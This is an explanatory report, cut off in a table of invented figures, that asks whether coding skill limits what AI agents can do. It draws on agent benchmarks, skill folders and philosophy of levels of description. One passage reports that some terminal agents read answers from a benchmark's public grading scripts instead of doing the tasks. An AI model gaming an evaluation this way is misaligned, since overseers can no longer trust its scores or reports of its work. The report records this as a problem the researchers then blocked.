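# "Everything on a computer is code": why it does not follow that coding skill limits what an AI agent can do

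## What the sentence can mean

An AI agent is a language model that acts on a computer as well as producing text. It receives a task in ordinary language, takes a step, looks at the result, and continues until it finishes or gives up. Everything on a computer is code, and people who discuss agents often conclude from this that an agent that codes well can do anything digital. That conclusion is a separate claim about which skill limits an agent, and it needs its own evidence.

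### One laptop order, three agents

Suppose a company lists approved equipment in a catalogue on its internal website, and a manager tells an agent to order a sales laptop with Adobe Acrobat for a new employee. This is a typical request. *WorkArena* (2024) uses a support worker who orders laptops for new hires from such a catalogue as its guiding example. It is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for scoring agents, and covers common work on the business platform ServiceNow.

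A computer's processors do their work by running machine instructions, which are elementary operations such as copying a number in memory, adding two numbers, or jumping to a different instruction if a result is zero. People rarely write these instructions by hand. They write programs in a language such as Python, and other software translates the programs into instructions. In *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering*, Ko, Abraham and colleagues define a program as a collection of specifications that a computing device can execute and that may take variable inputs. A program can therefore run again on values its author has not yet seen, which sets it apart from working out a sum once by hand.

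A graphical interface is the windows, menus and buttons that most people use to control a computer. A terminal is a window that takes typed commands and prints text in reply. Hyperdimensional's *Among the Agents*, an essay for readers who do not program, compares the two by replacing every "AGI" in a file with "transformative AI". This takes a single line in the terminal, while doing it with the mouse means finding the file, opening it in an editor and using find-and-replace. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that one program can send to another. The catalogue's API might accept an item's identifier, a quantity and a list of software, and send back an order number.

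A computer-use agent works through the graphical interface, clicking and typing as a person does. It receives a screenshot or a text outline of the page, specifies an action, and then receives the updated page. *cotomi Act* (2026), a paper on an agent that learns office routines by watching people, lists the steps for placing an order almost identical to this one: open the service catalogue, choose "Hardware", choose the sales laptop, set the quantity, tick the software options, type any further software requirements, click "Order Now", and copy the request number from the confirmation page.

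A tool-calling agent does not need the page. A developer has already written a fixed list of operations, which might include "order item". The model picks an operation and fills in its details, here the item (sales laptop), the quantity (one) and the software (Acrobat). Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *API Agents vs. GUI Agents*, describe the model's part this way and contrast it with writing a full program.

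A coding agent writes, runs and debugs its own commands and scripts as it works, usually in a terminal. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) identifies this as its distinctive feature, since other agents depend on predefined tools. To order the laptop, a coding agent would get a list of items from the catalogue's API, find the right identifier, write and send a request for one machine with Acrobat, and read the reply. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) records such a run for a "Standard Laptop". The agent's first two attempts failed because of the way the terminal treats quotation marks. It then wrote the order into a file and sent the contents to the API's ordering address, and the order went through.

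Machine instructions run in all three cases, from drawing the page to entering the order in the company's database. They would also run if the manager clicked "Order Now" in person, and nobody would call that programming. Only the coding agent writes a program of its own. The catalogue's developers wrote the code behind the button that the computer-use agent clicks, and a tool developer wrote the code behind "order item".

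The route can matter a great deal even with the same model. Bechard and colleagues ran all three kinds of agent on the same four models and gave each of them 90 catalogue orders. On average, the coding agent completed 96.1% of the orders, the computer-use agent 90.6%, and the tool-calling agent none. Eleven of the tool-calling agent's 83 operations were for the catalogue, but none of the eleven placed an order. In a run with an iPad Pro, it found the item but could not order it, so it tried to file a support ticket.

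### Three claims

Someone who says that everything on a computer is code may have any of these in mind:

- The implementation claim: every digital action, whoever or whatever starts it, runs as machine instructions.
- The reachability claim: for every digital task that someone might give an agent, there is a program the agent could write and run, with the access it has, that does the task.
- The skill claim: coding skill is what limits an agent's digital capability.

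The implementation claim is about computers and would hold even if there were no AI agents. The reachability claim is about whether an agent could write a program that does the task, which depends on the agent's access. If the catalogue takes orders through its API and the agent has a working password, the reachability claim holds for the laptop. It fails if the system rejects every order from the agent's account, because no script the agent writes will place one.

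In the skill claim, digital capability means the range of tasks on computers and networks that an agent completes, and how reliably it completes them. Coding skill limits this capability if it is the limiting factor, meaning the input that would raise success most if it alone were improved. Other candidates are the agent's access, its ability to read a screen, and its domain knowledge, which is knowledge of the field a task belongs to, such as a firm's purchasing policy. Evidence for the skill claim therefore has to compare the effect of improving coding skill with the effects of improving the other inputs.

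*cotomi Act* reports that success on catalogue tasks rose from 75.0% to 99.2%, averaged over six trials, once the agent received step-by-step routes like the one above. The steps are in plain English and contain no code, so knowing the procedure made a large difference while the agent's coding skill presumably stayed the same. But the trials did not also test an agent with better coding skill on the same tasks, so we can't tell from them whether procedural knowledge or coding skill matters more.

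### The argument in full

In conversation the argument tends to have one premise and a conclusion. Transformer's *Claude Code is about so much more than coding*, an article about Anthropic's coding agent, is a good example. Code, on its account, is "just a language by which we instruct computers to do things", and so an agent that can code can do almost anything people do on a computer. With the intermediate lines put in, the argument in its strong form runs:

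1. Every digital action runs as machine instructions.
2. Machine instructions are code.
3. So for every digital task there is code that an agent could write and run to do it.
4. So what limits an agent on a computer is how well it codes.
5. So an agent that codes well enough can do anything digital.

Line 1 is the implementation claim, line 3 is the reachability claim, and line 4 is the skill claim. The argument is missing a step between lines 2 and 3, and another between lines 3 and 4.

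**From implementation to reachability.** In line 2, "code" means whatever a processor runs, but in line 3 it means something the agent writes and has the means to run. When the manager clicks "Order Now", code on the company's server records the order, but that doesn't mean the server will accept a program or a request from the agent. The argument needs the further premise that the agent can use a program to trigger anything a person can trigger by hand. This may be true of some companies' systems but not others. Hyperdimensional, in an otherwise enthusiastic account of coding agents, says they can operate a lot of a computer through the command line, "but importantly not all of it".

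**From reachability to skill.** Suppose a ten-line script would order the right laptop. An agent that could easily write it may still fail because it doesn't know that sales staff get a lighter model, so its script runs correctly but orders the wrong laptop. Similarly, a novel is a sequence of keystrokes, but typing skill seldom limits a novelist. The argument needs a further premise, that getting better at writing the program would help more than getting better at any other part of the task, including knowing what the program should do. That is plausible for some tasks, but whether it holds across digital work in general is an empirical question, and lines 1 to 3 provide no evidence on it.

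### What counts as coding skill

Here, coding skill means the ability to write, run and fix programs that do what their author intends. It does not include naming a button to click or filling in a ready-made command.

The exclusion needs defending, because a computer-use agent also emits text, and the text can look like a line of code. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) includes the log of an agent ordering six MacBooks from a company catalogue. The agent's last output is click('a240'), where a240 is the page's label for the "Order Now" button. Another agent might emit "click(340, 220)", giving the button's position on the screen. In both cases the model is choosing from a short list of actions. OpenAI lists nine that its models can request, including click, scroll, type and drag, and Anthropic's *Computer use tool* offers 17 similar operations. The developer writes the program that turns each request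 into a real mouse or keyboard event, so the model's task is to locate the button and judge whether to press it now.

In *First Steps in Programming*, Blackwell draws a similar line for people, defining programming as specifying behaviour for some future occasion rather than directly manipulating what is in view. Someone who presses a key while writing a letter sees the character appear and can keep or delete it. Someone who records a keyboard macro, a series of keystrokes stored for later use, has to think about text that is not on the screen. Pressing the right arrow until the cursor reaches the end of the line works on the current line but fails on one of a different length, so the person recording the macro has to use the "end of line" key instead. This definition is broad enough to include setting a video recorder, but it excludes a single click.

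If clicks counted as code, so would any text that makes a computer act. A language model acts on a computer by emitting text, so its ability to do anything there would be coding skill. The claim that coding skill limits what an agent can do would then mean only that an agent's digital capability limits its digital capability. That is true by definition, so no experiment could test it. An agent that wrote excellent programs but could not find the "Order Now" button would count as a poor coder. Blackwell similarly objects that one textbook's definition of programming could refer to "almost any human cognitive skill".

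Some cases are close to the line. In OSWorld, a benchmark of 361 computer-use tasks, the model controls the mouse and keyboard by writing Python, as the research group Epoch AI explains in a review of the benchmark. OpenAI documents a similar arrangement for its own models. A line of Python that clicks once at a given point still only names a button, even though it is written as code. A loop that reads a spreadsheet and fills in one order form per row is a program, even if it does everything with the mouse. The laptop order counts as coding because the agent wrote the API request itself, ran it, read the error and fixed it, but it is also a close case, since one request with a few values in it is similar to a completed "order item" form.

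Some agents also combine ways of working. *CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that both clicks and writes code, and the enthusiasm in Transformer is for a coding agent used with an extension that lets it control a web browser. When such an agent succeeds at a task, the success may not be due to its coding.

The skill claim can mislead anyone who has to judge what an agent could do, including dangerous things. An assessor who accepts it will read a coding score as a measure of everything the agent could do on a computer. Ivanov and colleagues note that during 2025 the top score rose from 49% to 78% on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model repairs faults in real software and passes if the software's tests then succeed. If the skill claim were true, that rise would also be good evidence that agents had become better at running a purchasing department. But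 the benchmark's requests and checks are technical and involve little business context, so a model that would order laptops against company policy loses no marks for it. The assessor could also underestimate an agent, since one with a middling coding score may click well enough to order laptops all day. The name of a test is not a reliable guide to which skill it measures. Epoch AI found that about 15% of OSWorld's tasks need only a terminal, and that in roughly another 30% terminal commands and Python scripts can replace much of the clicking, so a good "computer-use" score may partly reflect skill at writing code.

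## The case that coding skill is the general skill for computer work

Shakeel Hashim, who has no coding experience, argued in Transformer in January 2026 that Claude Code is a general-purpose agent. He reports that over two weeks it drafted his tax filing from bank statements and invoices, booked theatre tickets on a date that suited his calendar, planned a holiday, and built tools that will save his team about half a day of work each week. He reasons that because code is how people instruct computers, the agent can very probably do anything that happens on a computer, whether or not anyone would call it a coding task.

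Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, reached a similar view by building agents. It once expected that agents for research, finance and marketing would each need their own tools and surrounding software. *Building agents with Skills* (2026) explains this change of mind under a heading that includes the words "code is all you need", and describes code as "an interface for agents to do almost any digital work". To produce a financial report, for example, an agent can request data through APIs, store it in files, analyse it in Python and write up the result. Apart from the model, this takes little more than a file system and bash, a program that runs commands typed in a terminal.

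Anthropic renamed its software kit for building agents from the Claude Code SDK to the Claude Agent SDK, citing its "broader capabilities for building AI agents beyond coding tasks". OpenAI has also moved beyond coding with its coding agent, Codex. In *Codex as a platform*, Bonamy and Choi (2026) invite developers to use the software that runs Codex in products for other kinds of work. According to The Next Web, 20% of Codex's 5 million weekly users are not developers, and such users are adopting it three times faster than engineers.

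Other versions of the claim come from people with a financial stake in agents. Partee (2026), in *Coding Agents Are the Foundation for Every Agent You'll Ever Build*, writes of coding agents that "as we make them better, everything else gets better too". Partee's company, Arcade.dev, sells systems that control what agents may access. The article grew out of a joint talk with Harrison Chase of LangChain, which makes software for building agents. Treybig, who predicts that all agents will become coding agents, invests in AI start-ups. Simon Willison, an independent developer, has less of a financial stake. His *Claude Skills are awesome, maybe a bigger deal than MCP* (2025) calls Claude Code "poorly named" because it can automate anything a person can do by typing commands. This claim is narrower than Hashim's, since people do many things on a computer without typing commands.

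### How writing code helps an agent

Treybig gives the example of an agent that has to score the finances of many companies. It has one tool that searches for companies and another that fetches a company's financial records. Suppose there are 200 companies. A tool-calling agent requests the records, and all 200 come back as text for the model to read. The model then works out the scores and copies them into a final request to save them. A coding agent can write one script, which in words might run:

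1. Call the search tool and store the list of companies.
2. For each company on the list, call the records tool. If it returns nothing, add the company's name to a second list, "missing", and go on to the next.
3. Otherwise, divide the company's debt by its revenue and store the answer beside its name.
4. Sort the companies by this score and save the full table to a file.
5. Print the ten highest scores and the number of missing companies.

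The model writes this once and reads back eleven lines. The loop applies the same steps to every company, and the computer does the division, which Treybig considers "very, very unreliable" when a model does it in text. The 200 records stay in the program's variables, which are named places to store values. *ProgAgent* (2026) describes the same arrangement for tool use in general, in which the program calls the tools and only what it prints goes back to the model. But the decision in line 3 to score a company by dividing its debt by its revenue has little to do with programming. If that is a poor way to score companies, the script will produce up to 200 bad scores without reporting an error.

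Keeping material away from the model matters because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and may work less well as the window fills up. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes an agent that copies the transcript of a sales meeting from Google Drive into a customer record. With separate tool calls, the model must read the whole transcript and write it out again in the next request. For a two-hour meeting, that could add 50,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). A script passes the transcript directly from one service to the other. Tool descriptions also take up space. An agent with thousands of tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link agents to outside services, may have to read every description before it starts. In Anthropic's example, storing the descriptions as files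 and opening only the relevant ones cut the total from 150,000 tokens to 2,000.

Files also serve as memory. An agent on a task that takes hours can save partial results and notes, continue with an empty context window, and read back what it needs. Partee points out that storage is much cheaper than running a model, and that people can inspect the files afterwards.

Programs also tend to report what went wrong. *Building an Agent That Leverages Throwaway Code* includes the log of an agent asked to look up the computer's IP address (its number on the network) and make a picture of it. The agent's first drawing script used the matplotlib library and crashed, with a message showing that the library had looked for a web page to draw on and found none. The agent then rewrote the script with another library, Pillow, and saved the picture. Software already produces error messages for human programmers,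 so nobody had to design this feedback for the agent.

Finally, an agent that can program can make a tool that its developers never supplied. Treybig writes that ChatGPT once had special tools for panning across and zooming into images, and that it now writes image-processing code, which can do far more. The tool-calling agent that found the iPad in the company catalogue needed such a tool, because it had no operation for ordering the iPad. An agent can also keep the tools it makes. Anthropic's staff noticed that Claude kept writing the same script to apply the company's style to slides, so they asked it to save the script for reuse.

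However, code that a model has just written could do almost anything, so the developer has to run it in a sealed-off environment, limit its resources and monitor it. Anthropic acknowledges that direct tool calls avoid this work.

### Experiments on code and ready-made tools

The best-known early test is CodeAct, from *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Seventeen models called tools in three ways: by writing Python, by filling in JSON (a standard text format for structured data), or by writing a line of text in a fixed pattern. The first tasks needed only one call at a time, so loops and variables could not help. Python was the best format for 8 of the 17 models. One version of GPT-4 scored higher with JSON (82.7%) than with Python (76.7%).

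The researchers then wrote 82 harder tasks in areas such as finance, travel planning and web browsing, most of which needed several calls to several tools. A model had up to ten turns, and its answer had to match the correct one exactly. Python was now best for 12 of the 17 models. The same version of GPT-4 solved 74.4% of the tasks with Python, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON, and with Python it needed about two fewer turns on average. The contrast between the two experiments suggests that code helped mainly by letting a model combine calls. Code did little for weak models, and none of the eight open-source models solved more than 16% of the tasks in any format.

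Those models are now long out of date. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared Python with JSON on 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026, using 309 items from a benchmark that checks whether a model calls the right functions with the right details. Python matched or beat JSON for 11 models, with gains of up to 10.6 percentage points. Its advantage was 18.8 points for chains of twelve or more calls, where one result feeds into the next. When the task needed 100 separate calls at once, Claude Sonnet 5 never produced the full set in JSON and always did so in Python, presumably because a loop is no longer for 100 calls than for ten. However, the test functions only repeat their inputs, so these results show how well models specify calls, not how well they finish a job.

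Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, came closer to office work. They used TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company with 174 tasks, and APEX-Agents, which has 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The same two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, worked in several ways, including calling ready-made tools one by one, writing scripts that could use only those tools, and using a terminal alone. Their average scores were:

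| How the agent acts | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made tools, one call at a time | 44.9% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 39.8% |
| Scripts limited to those tools | 52.9% | 45.1% | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Terminal only | 69.4% | 67.1% | 48.5% | 44.6% |

The terminal did best in every column. Scripts limited to the ready-made tools (the middle row) can also loop over calls and keep results in variables, but they clearly beat separate calls in only one column. Much of the terminal's advantage must therefore have come from something other than loops and variables. One possible reason is that commands could reach things the tool list did not cover. Another is that developers train leading models heavily on bash. On TheAgentCompany, 92% of terminal calls ran successfully, against 65% of the limited scripts.

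The terminal's reach also had a drawback. During development, some agents with a terminal found answers in the benchmark's public grading scripts instead of doing the work, so Mak and colleagues blocked access to the scripts. They also encouraged agents to save tools for later tasks, as Claude did with its slide script, but found no detectable gain in scores.

### The best interface and the limiting skill

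The case so far mixes two claims. One is that code is the best interface, meaning an agent gets more done by writing programs than by clicking or choosing from a list. The other, the skill claim, is that coding skill limits the agent. The first can be true without the second, just as an international team may work best in English even if nobody's English is holding the project up.

Most of the arguments for this view support only the claim about the interface. Anthropic's post itself uses the word "interface". Treybig finds the combination of a language model and a computer powerful "regardless of whether you actually need to write code". Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's Barry Zhang as saying that "bash + filesystem were all we needed", which describes the equipment around the model. Partee argues that a coding agent becomes a sales agent if its developer replaces the compiler (the program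 that turns source code into a form a computer can run) with a customer database. That is a point about design, and the main problem Partee still sees is giving agents the right permissions, which coding skill would not solve.

The 2025 survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* gives this case even less support. It describes each tool an agent uses as "fundamentally embodied in code". This is a version of the implementation claim, and it is just as true when the agent writes no program and only fills in the tool's details.

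The experiments also mainly test the interface, because each compares a model with itself. GPT-5.5 was equally good at coding in every row of the table, so its gain of almost 22 points on TheAgentCompany came from a change in how it could act. Patel and colleagues did find that a coding fault held back three models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini wrote the symbol for a line break where their scripts needed an actual line break, so any script longer than one line crashed. Their accuracy was about 80% with JSON and 20 to 27 points lower with Python, so the fault limited them only when they had to write code.

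Partee's sentence about everything else getting better expresses the skill claim, or something close to it. So does OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), in which the company writes that "by pushing the frontier of what a coding agent can do" it is also opening up more knowledge work. OpenAI's own scores partly support this. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of terminal skills, up from 62.2% for the earlier GPT-5.2. On a version of OSWorld, which tests computer use, the score rose from 37.9% to 64.7%. But on GDPval, which covers knowledge work in 44 occupations, both models scored 70.9%. The models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show what caused these results, but a supporter of the skill claim would have expected the GDPval score to rise.

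Hashim gives a different reason to care about coding skill. He expects the "real gains" to come from Claude Code's ability to automate its own research and development. He cites Boris Cherny, Claude Code's lead developer, who said that the tool had written all of his contributions to it over thirty days. If better coding speeds up AI research, it could make future models better at everything, including tax law and purchasing policy. Coding skill would then matter a lot for future agents, even if something else limits today's agents on most tasks.

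### Expertise as a text file

Anthropic qualifies its slogan in the next part of the post, where it calls domain expertise "the missing piece". It asks who should file your taxes, a mathematical genius who works everything out from first principles or a professional who has filed thousands of returns. Most people would choose the professional. Anthropic compares today's agents to the genius because they often lack important context, can't easily absorb what an organisation knows, and don't automatically learn from repeated tasks. Hashim also thinks Claude Code is closer to "someone smart on their first day of work" than to an expert, although he reports that it got everything right in the draft of his tax filing.

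Mak and colleagues found signs of the same gap. The terminal helped much less on APEX-Agents than on TheAgentCompany, and the choice of interface made the least difference in corporate law. Whichever interface they used, agents failed on APEX-Agents mostly because they missed requirements, misapplied professional rules or definitions, or got numbers or formats wrong.

Anthropic's remedy is a folder of instructions for a particular kind of work. The company calls this a "skill", but this report calls it a "skill folder" to avoid confusion with coding skill. At first the model sees only the folder's name and a short description, which take about 50 tokens. If the folder looks relevant, the model opens the main instructions, which take about 500 tokens and may point to longer documents or scripts. The folder for Anthropic's slides lists the colours for each type of slide and includes an instruction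 to run the saved styling script. A folder for building financial models may be as long as 800 lines. Engineers write these folders, and so do product managers and analysts.

People who hold this view can reply that once an agent can code, people can supply the expertise as text. Willison imagines a set of folders explaining where to find US census data, how to load and publish it, and how an experienced reporter looks for stories in new figures. These text files, with perhaps a couple of scripts, would make a "data journalism agent". He adds that skill folders depend entirely on the model being able to open files and run commands. On this account, an agent needs coding ability first, and experts can add domain knowledge later without building a new agent.

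The reply is a good argument for building agents this way, but it doesn't support the claim about coding skill. Reading instructions takes hardly any coding skill. The agent in *cotomi Act*, for example, followed its step-by-step routes by clicking through web pages. If a text file lets an agent do a task it used to fail, and its coding skill hasn't changed, then missing knowledge was what limited it on that task, even if that limit is easy to remove, as the reply implies.

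How much work it takes to give an agent expertise through skill folders depends on how much of that expertise people can write down. In their talk *Don't Build Agents, Build Skills Instead*, Zhang and Murag (2025), both on Anthropic's staff, say that the folders capture procedures and not every kind of memory or information. A simple folder may be a single page, but a sophisticated one could take weeks or months to build and maintain. The talk included no measurements of how much the folders improve an agent's work.

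## The case that the argument confuses two levels of description

Someone can accept the last section's account of what coding agents do well and still object to the argument that starts from "everything on a computer is code". That sentence describes a computer at one level, and the claim about skill uses another. A level of description is a vocabulary for stating what a system does. When the coding agent ordered the laptop, an observer could have described the event as changing voltages, machine instructions, a request to the catalogue's API, or the purchase of a laptop for a new employee. All four descriptions would be true, but a person who understands one may not understand the others.

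The computer scientist Allen Newell set out these levels in *The Knowledge Level* (1980). Electronic devices are at the bottom, followed by circuits, which handle currents and voltages, then logic, which handles bits, and then programs, which handle symbols. Newell defined each level in two ways. The first uses only the level's own terms, so programmers can work without knowing logic circuits, and designers of logic circuits can work without knowing electrical ones. The second reduces the level to the one below, so that every feature of a program has a counterpart in the logic that runs it. Newell considered neither definition more fundamental.

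Newell then proposed a level above the program, the knowledge level. Describing a system at this level means crediting it with knowledge and goals, and expecting it to choose actions that, as far as it knows, will achieve those goals. One of Newell's examples is "Sure, he'll fix it. He knows about cars." We can predict what the person will do from this description, which doesn't mention how his brain stores facts about cars. Similarly, if an agent orders the wrong laptop because it doesn't know which one sales staff get, that explanation holds whether it placed the order by clicking, filling in a ready-made operation or writing a script.

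Newell also called the knowledge level "radically incomplete", because much of what a system does can be explained only at the level below. The coding agent's first two attempts to order a laptop failed because of quotation marks, although it had already chosen which laptop to order. So failures can start at either level, and we can't tell from the implementation claim which kind is more common.

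### A constant cannot explain a difference

The implementation claim is true of every agent, every task and every degree of skill. In the trials on the company catalogue, the coding agent completed almost every order and the tool-calling agent completed none. Every attempt by both agents ran as machine instructions, so that fact can't explain the gap or predict which orders would go through.

For the same reason, a fire investigator blames a kitchen fire on the gas leak and doesn't mention oxygen, although the fire needed both. Kitchens that don't burn also contain oxygen. In a laboratory where some chambers hold air and others a vacuum, oxygen could well explain which samples burned, because there its presence varies. But the implementation claim is true of every digital task, because an action that didn't run as machine instructions would not be a digital action.

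Ward (2023) similarly argues in *Explaining Individual Differences* that psychological variation between people needs explaining in its own right, and needs its own account of what a good explanation is. Most psychologists look for generalisations that hold across people, and philosophers of science have mostly written about explanations of those. A theory of how human memory works may leave open why one person remembers more than another.

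The skill claim is about variation, since it concerns what would raise an agent's success most. Coding skill does vary between agents, so it could explain differences in what they achieve. The objection shows only that the implementation claim is no evidence for the skill claim, which could still be true. To support it, a supporter has to argue from facts about agents and tasks.

### The argument proves too much

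The same reasoning works just as well, or as badly, for transistors, the tiny switches that make up a processor:

1. Every digital action is a pattern of voltages in transistors.
2. So for every digital task there is a pattern of voltages that does it.
3. So what limits an agent on a computer is how well it understands transistors.

Line 1 is as true as the implementation claim, but a payroll clerk doesn't need to study semiconductor physics. Similarly, a processor runs machine instructions, not Python, so if an agent were limited by its skill in whatever the processor runs, skill in machine code should matter more than skill in Python. Very few programmers write machine code, and the coding agents described so far used Python and terminal commands.

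The physicist Philip Anderson (1972) objected to a similar step in the sciences in *More Is Different*. He accepted that the same basic laws govern all ordinary matter, including human minds and bodies. Some physicists concluded from this that only the search for those laws was fundamental, and that everything else was applying them. Anderson replied that being able to reduce everything to simple laws does not imply being able to start from those laws and rebuild the world. He used the term "constructionist" hypothesis for the belief that the first ability brings the second.

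Anderson's clearest example is superconductivity, in which some materials carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. Physicists had all the basic laws they needed to explain it for 30 years before anyone did. They lacked an idea about how huge numbers of particles behave together. Anderson says such ideas are hard to derive because a property like shape is exact only for a body with infinitely many particles, not for three, four or ten whirling around each other. To predict from the basic laws that an atomic nucleus can be shaped like a football, a physicist would have to solve a problem with infinitely many particles and then apply the answer to a nucleus that has far fewer. Physicists reached the result by borrowing the idea of shape from everyday objects.

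Anderson lists the sciences in order, from particle physics through chemistry and biology to psychology and the social sciences. What each one studies obeys the laws of the science before it, but he denies that any of them is "just applied" physics, chemistry or biology, because each needs new concepts. Payroll also needs its own concepts, such as overtime and tax allowances, which a list of processor instructions doesn't contain. Anderson was cautious about such comparisons, and wrote that there may be no useful parallel between simple cases in physics and complex cultural ones, except that building a system up from its parts is generally far harder than breaking it down into them. Superconductivity therefore doesn't prove anything about payroll, but it is a well-documented case in which people knew the lower-level laws and still lacked what they needed to explain it.

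In *Special Sciences* (1974), the philosopher Jerry Fodor gives an example from economics. Every exchange of money is a physical event, but some exchanges involve strings of wampum (shell beads), some dollar bills, and some signing a cheque. A physical description covering them all would be a long list of alternatives with nothing interesting in common. Economists can still state laws about money, such as Gresham's law that bad money drives out good. Fodor accepts that every event is physical, but he calls it "a considerable confusion" to equate this with the claim that every kind of thing in economics or psychology matches a kind of thing in physics.

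A firm can pay its staff by typing amounts into a bank's website, uploading a file, or running a script. These methods have little in common as code, but with each of them the right people should receive the right amounts on the right day. The rule that overtime earns one and a half times the normal rate applies to all three, and a person can know that rule without knowing how any of the methods works.

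Philosophers dispute Fodor's larger conclusions about how independent the other sciences are from physics. In *Why is there Anything Except Physics*, Loewer (2019) spells out one reading of them and calls it "immensely implausible". The point about wages depends only on Fodor's distinction between the two claims.

*The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (Sober, 1999) raises a more serious challenge, using an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch on a side. A 15/16-inch cubical peg passes through the square hole but not the round one, because each face is about 1.33 inches from corner to corner. Putnam held that these measurements explain what happens, and that a description of every molecule in the peg and board does not, because it hides the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Sober replies that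 an account with more detail than the listener wants is still an explanation, unlike the suggestion that the peg fits because it is green. Similarly, chemists who identify the harmful ingredients in smoke are explaining why smoking causes cancer, even if different cigarettes contain different ones.

If Sober is right, people who say that everything is code could really explain why an agent ordered the wrong laptop by tracing every instruction that ran. But every instruction might have run correctly, so someone would have to compare the order with the firm's purchasing policy to see that it was a mistake. In a reply to Putnam, the philosopher Andrew Lugg quotes Putnam as saying that the structure of the peg and board is enough to deduce that they are rigid, but the structure of the brain is not enough to deduce that capitalism exists. That takes further facts, which are accidental from the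 point of view of brain science. Purchasing policy is likewise accidental to how a processor works, since the processor would run equally well under a different policy.

Computer scientists warn against arguing from what is possible in principle. Alan Turing described a simple imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. With enough time and tape, it could run any program that an ordinary computer can run, including a payroll, but nobody would want to write one for it. Perlis (1982), in *Epigrams on Programming*, calls this the "Turing tar-pit", where "everything is possible but nothing of interest is easy". The University of Washington's *Tradeoff between expressiveness and performance*, a page of course notes, uses the remark to distinguish what a programmer can write in principle from what a language is effective for. Even where the reachability claim is true and a program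 for the task exists, its existence does not show what makes it hard to produce. The difficulty could be the coding, the payroll rules, or getting hold of the data.

### A complete record of a chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how much detailed knowledge of a lower level helps a researcher understand a higher one. Many neuroscientists hope that large enough recordings of brain activity will reveal how brains process information. They can't easily check their methods on a brain, because nobody knows the right answer. Jonas and Kording therefore tried the methods on the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and games consoles. Jonas says in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* that "we understand it on every level".

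The study used a simulation that gave the state of all 3,510 of the chip's transistors at every moment. It treated starting up each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as a "behaviour" of the chip. In one experiment, the researchers disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of a brain. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games from starting. The remaining 385 mattered to some games but not others, and some of them mattered to only one. A researcher who didn't know the chip might conclude that one of these was a "Donkey Kong transistor", but they do simple jobs such as helping to add two numbers, and none of them is there for a particular game.

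Other methods were misleading in similar ways. Some transistors switched on more often when the most recently displayed pixel had a certain brightness, but the five that Jonas and Kording present had no direct part in setting the brightness. They also tested whether past activity in one region of the chip helped to predict activity in another, a method neuroscientists use to infer which regions influence others. The test found some real connections, but in Pitfall it missed the influence of the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of arithmetic, on its other small stores of data. When they summarised the activity of all the transistors as six signals, some matched the chip's clock and another matched its switching between reading and writing memory. None of this led them to the description that electrical engineering students learn, that a processor fetches an instruction, decodes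 it, carries it out and moves on to the next.

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from a processor to a brain. They also note that they recorded only games starting up, and that tests isolating one operation at a time might have revealed more. The comparison with AI agents is even looser, since an agent writing a payroll script doesn't need to work out how the chip functions. One part of it still holds, though. The same 3,510 transistors ran all three games, so the differences between Donkey Kong and Pitfall come from the game programs rather than the chip. Similarly, two payroll scripts can run without errors on the same machine, in the same language, and differ only in whether they follow the right rules.

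### The clerk and the programmer

Suppose a clerk who has never written a program runs a small firm's payroll with commercial software. Each month the clerk enters everyone's hours, notices when an employee has started parental leave and changes their type of pay, compares the total with the previous month's, and sends the payments before the bank's deadline.

Suppose too that a good programmer who knows nothing about payroll writes a script for the same firm. It multiplies each person's hours by an hourly rate, deducts tax and produces a file of payments. The script does exactly what the programmer intended, but it pays overtime at the ordinary rate and deducts tax from pension contributions that should be exempt, so many of the payslips are wrong.

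The clerk, who has no coding skill, completes a digital task that the skilled programmer fails at. Newell similarly remarked in 1980 that managers could deal with a computer in terms of its main components "with no knowledge of programming".

The skill claim is about the agent's own coding skill, not the total coding skill that went into its surroundings. A supporter of the claim might point out that somebody had to write the clerk's software. The clerk does depend on that work, and will be stuck if the law creates a new kind of leave that the software can't handle. But the clerk also depends on the people who keep the electricity on, and nobody counts their expertise as the clerk's own.

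The reply that agents are not like people is harder to dismiss. A programmer may know nothing about overtime, but a language model has usually learned from a great deal of text about employment and tax, so its abilities may not be as separate as the clerk's and the programmer's. Evidence from agents still supports the same conclusion, though less dramatically. The computer-use agent completed most of its catalogue orders without writing a program, and agents doing professional tasks in a terminal often failed because they misapplied a rule or missed a requirement. These cases show that coding skill isn't always necessary or sufficient, but not how often it is the limit for an agent that has some coding skill, domain knowledge and access.

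### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an agent completes a payroll task only if three things go right. Its program has to do what the agent intends, the agent has to intend the right thing under the payroll rules, and the firm's systems have to let the action through. If these are independent of each other, the chance of success is

success = coding × domain knowledge × access

The figures in this table are invented to show how the formula behaves:

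| | Coding | Domain knowledge | Access | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.380 |
| Agent A with perfect coding | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.400 |
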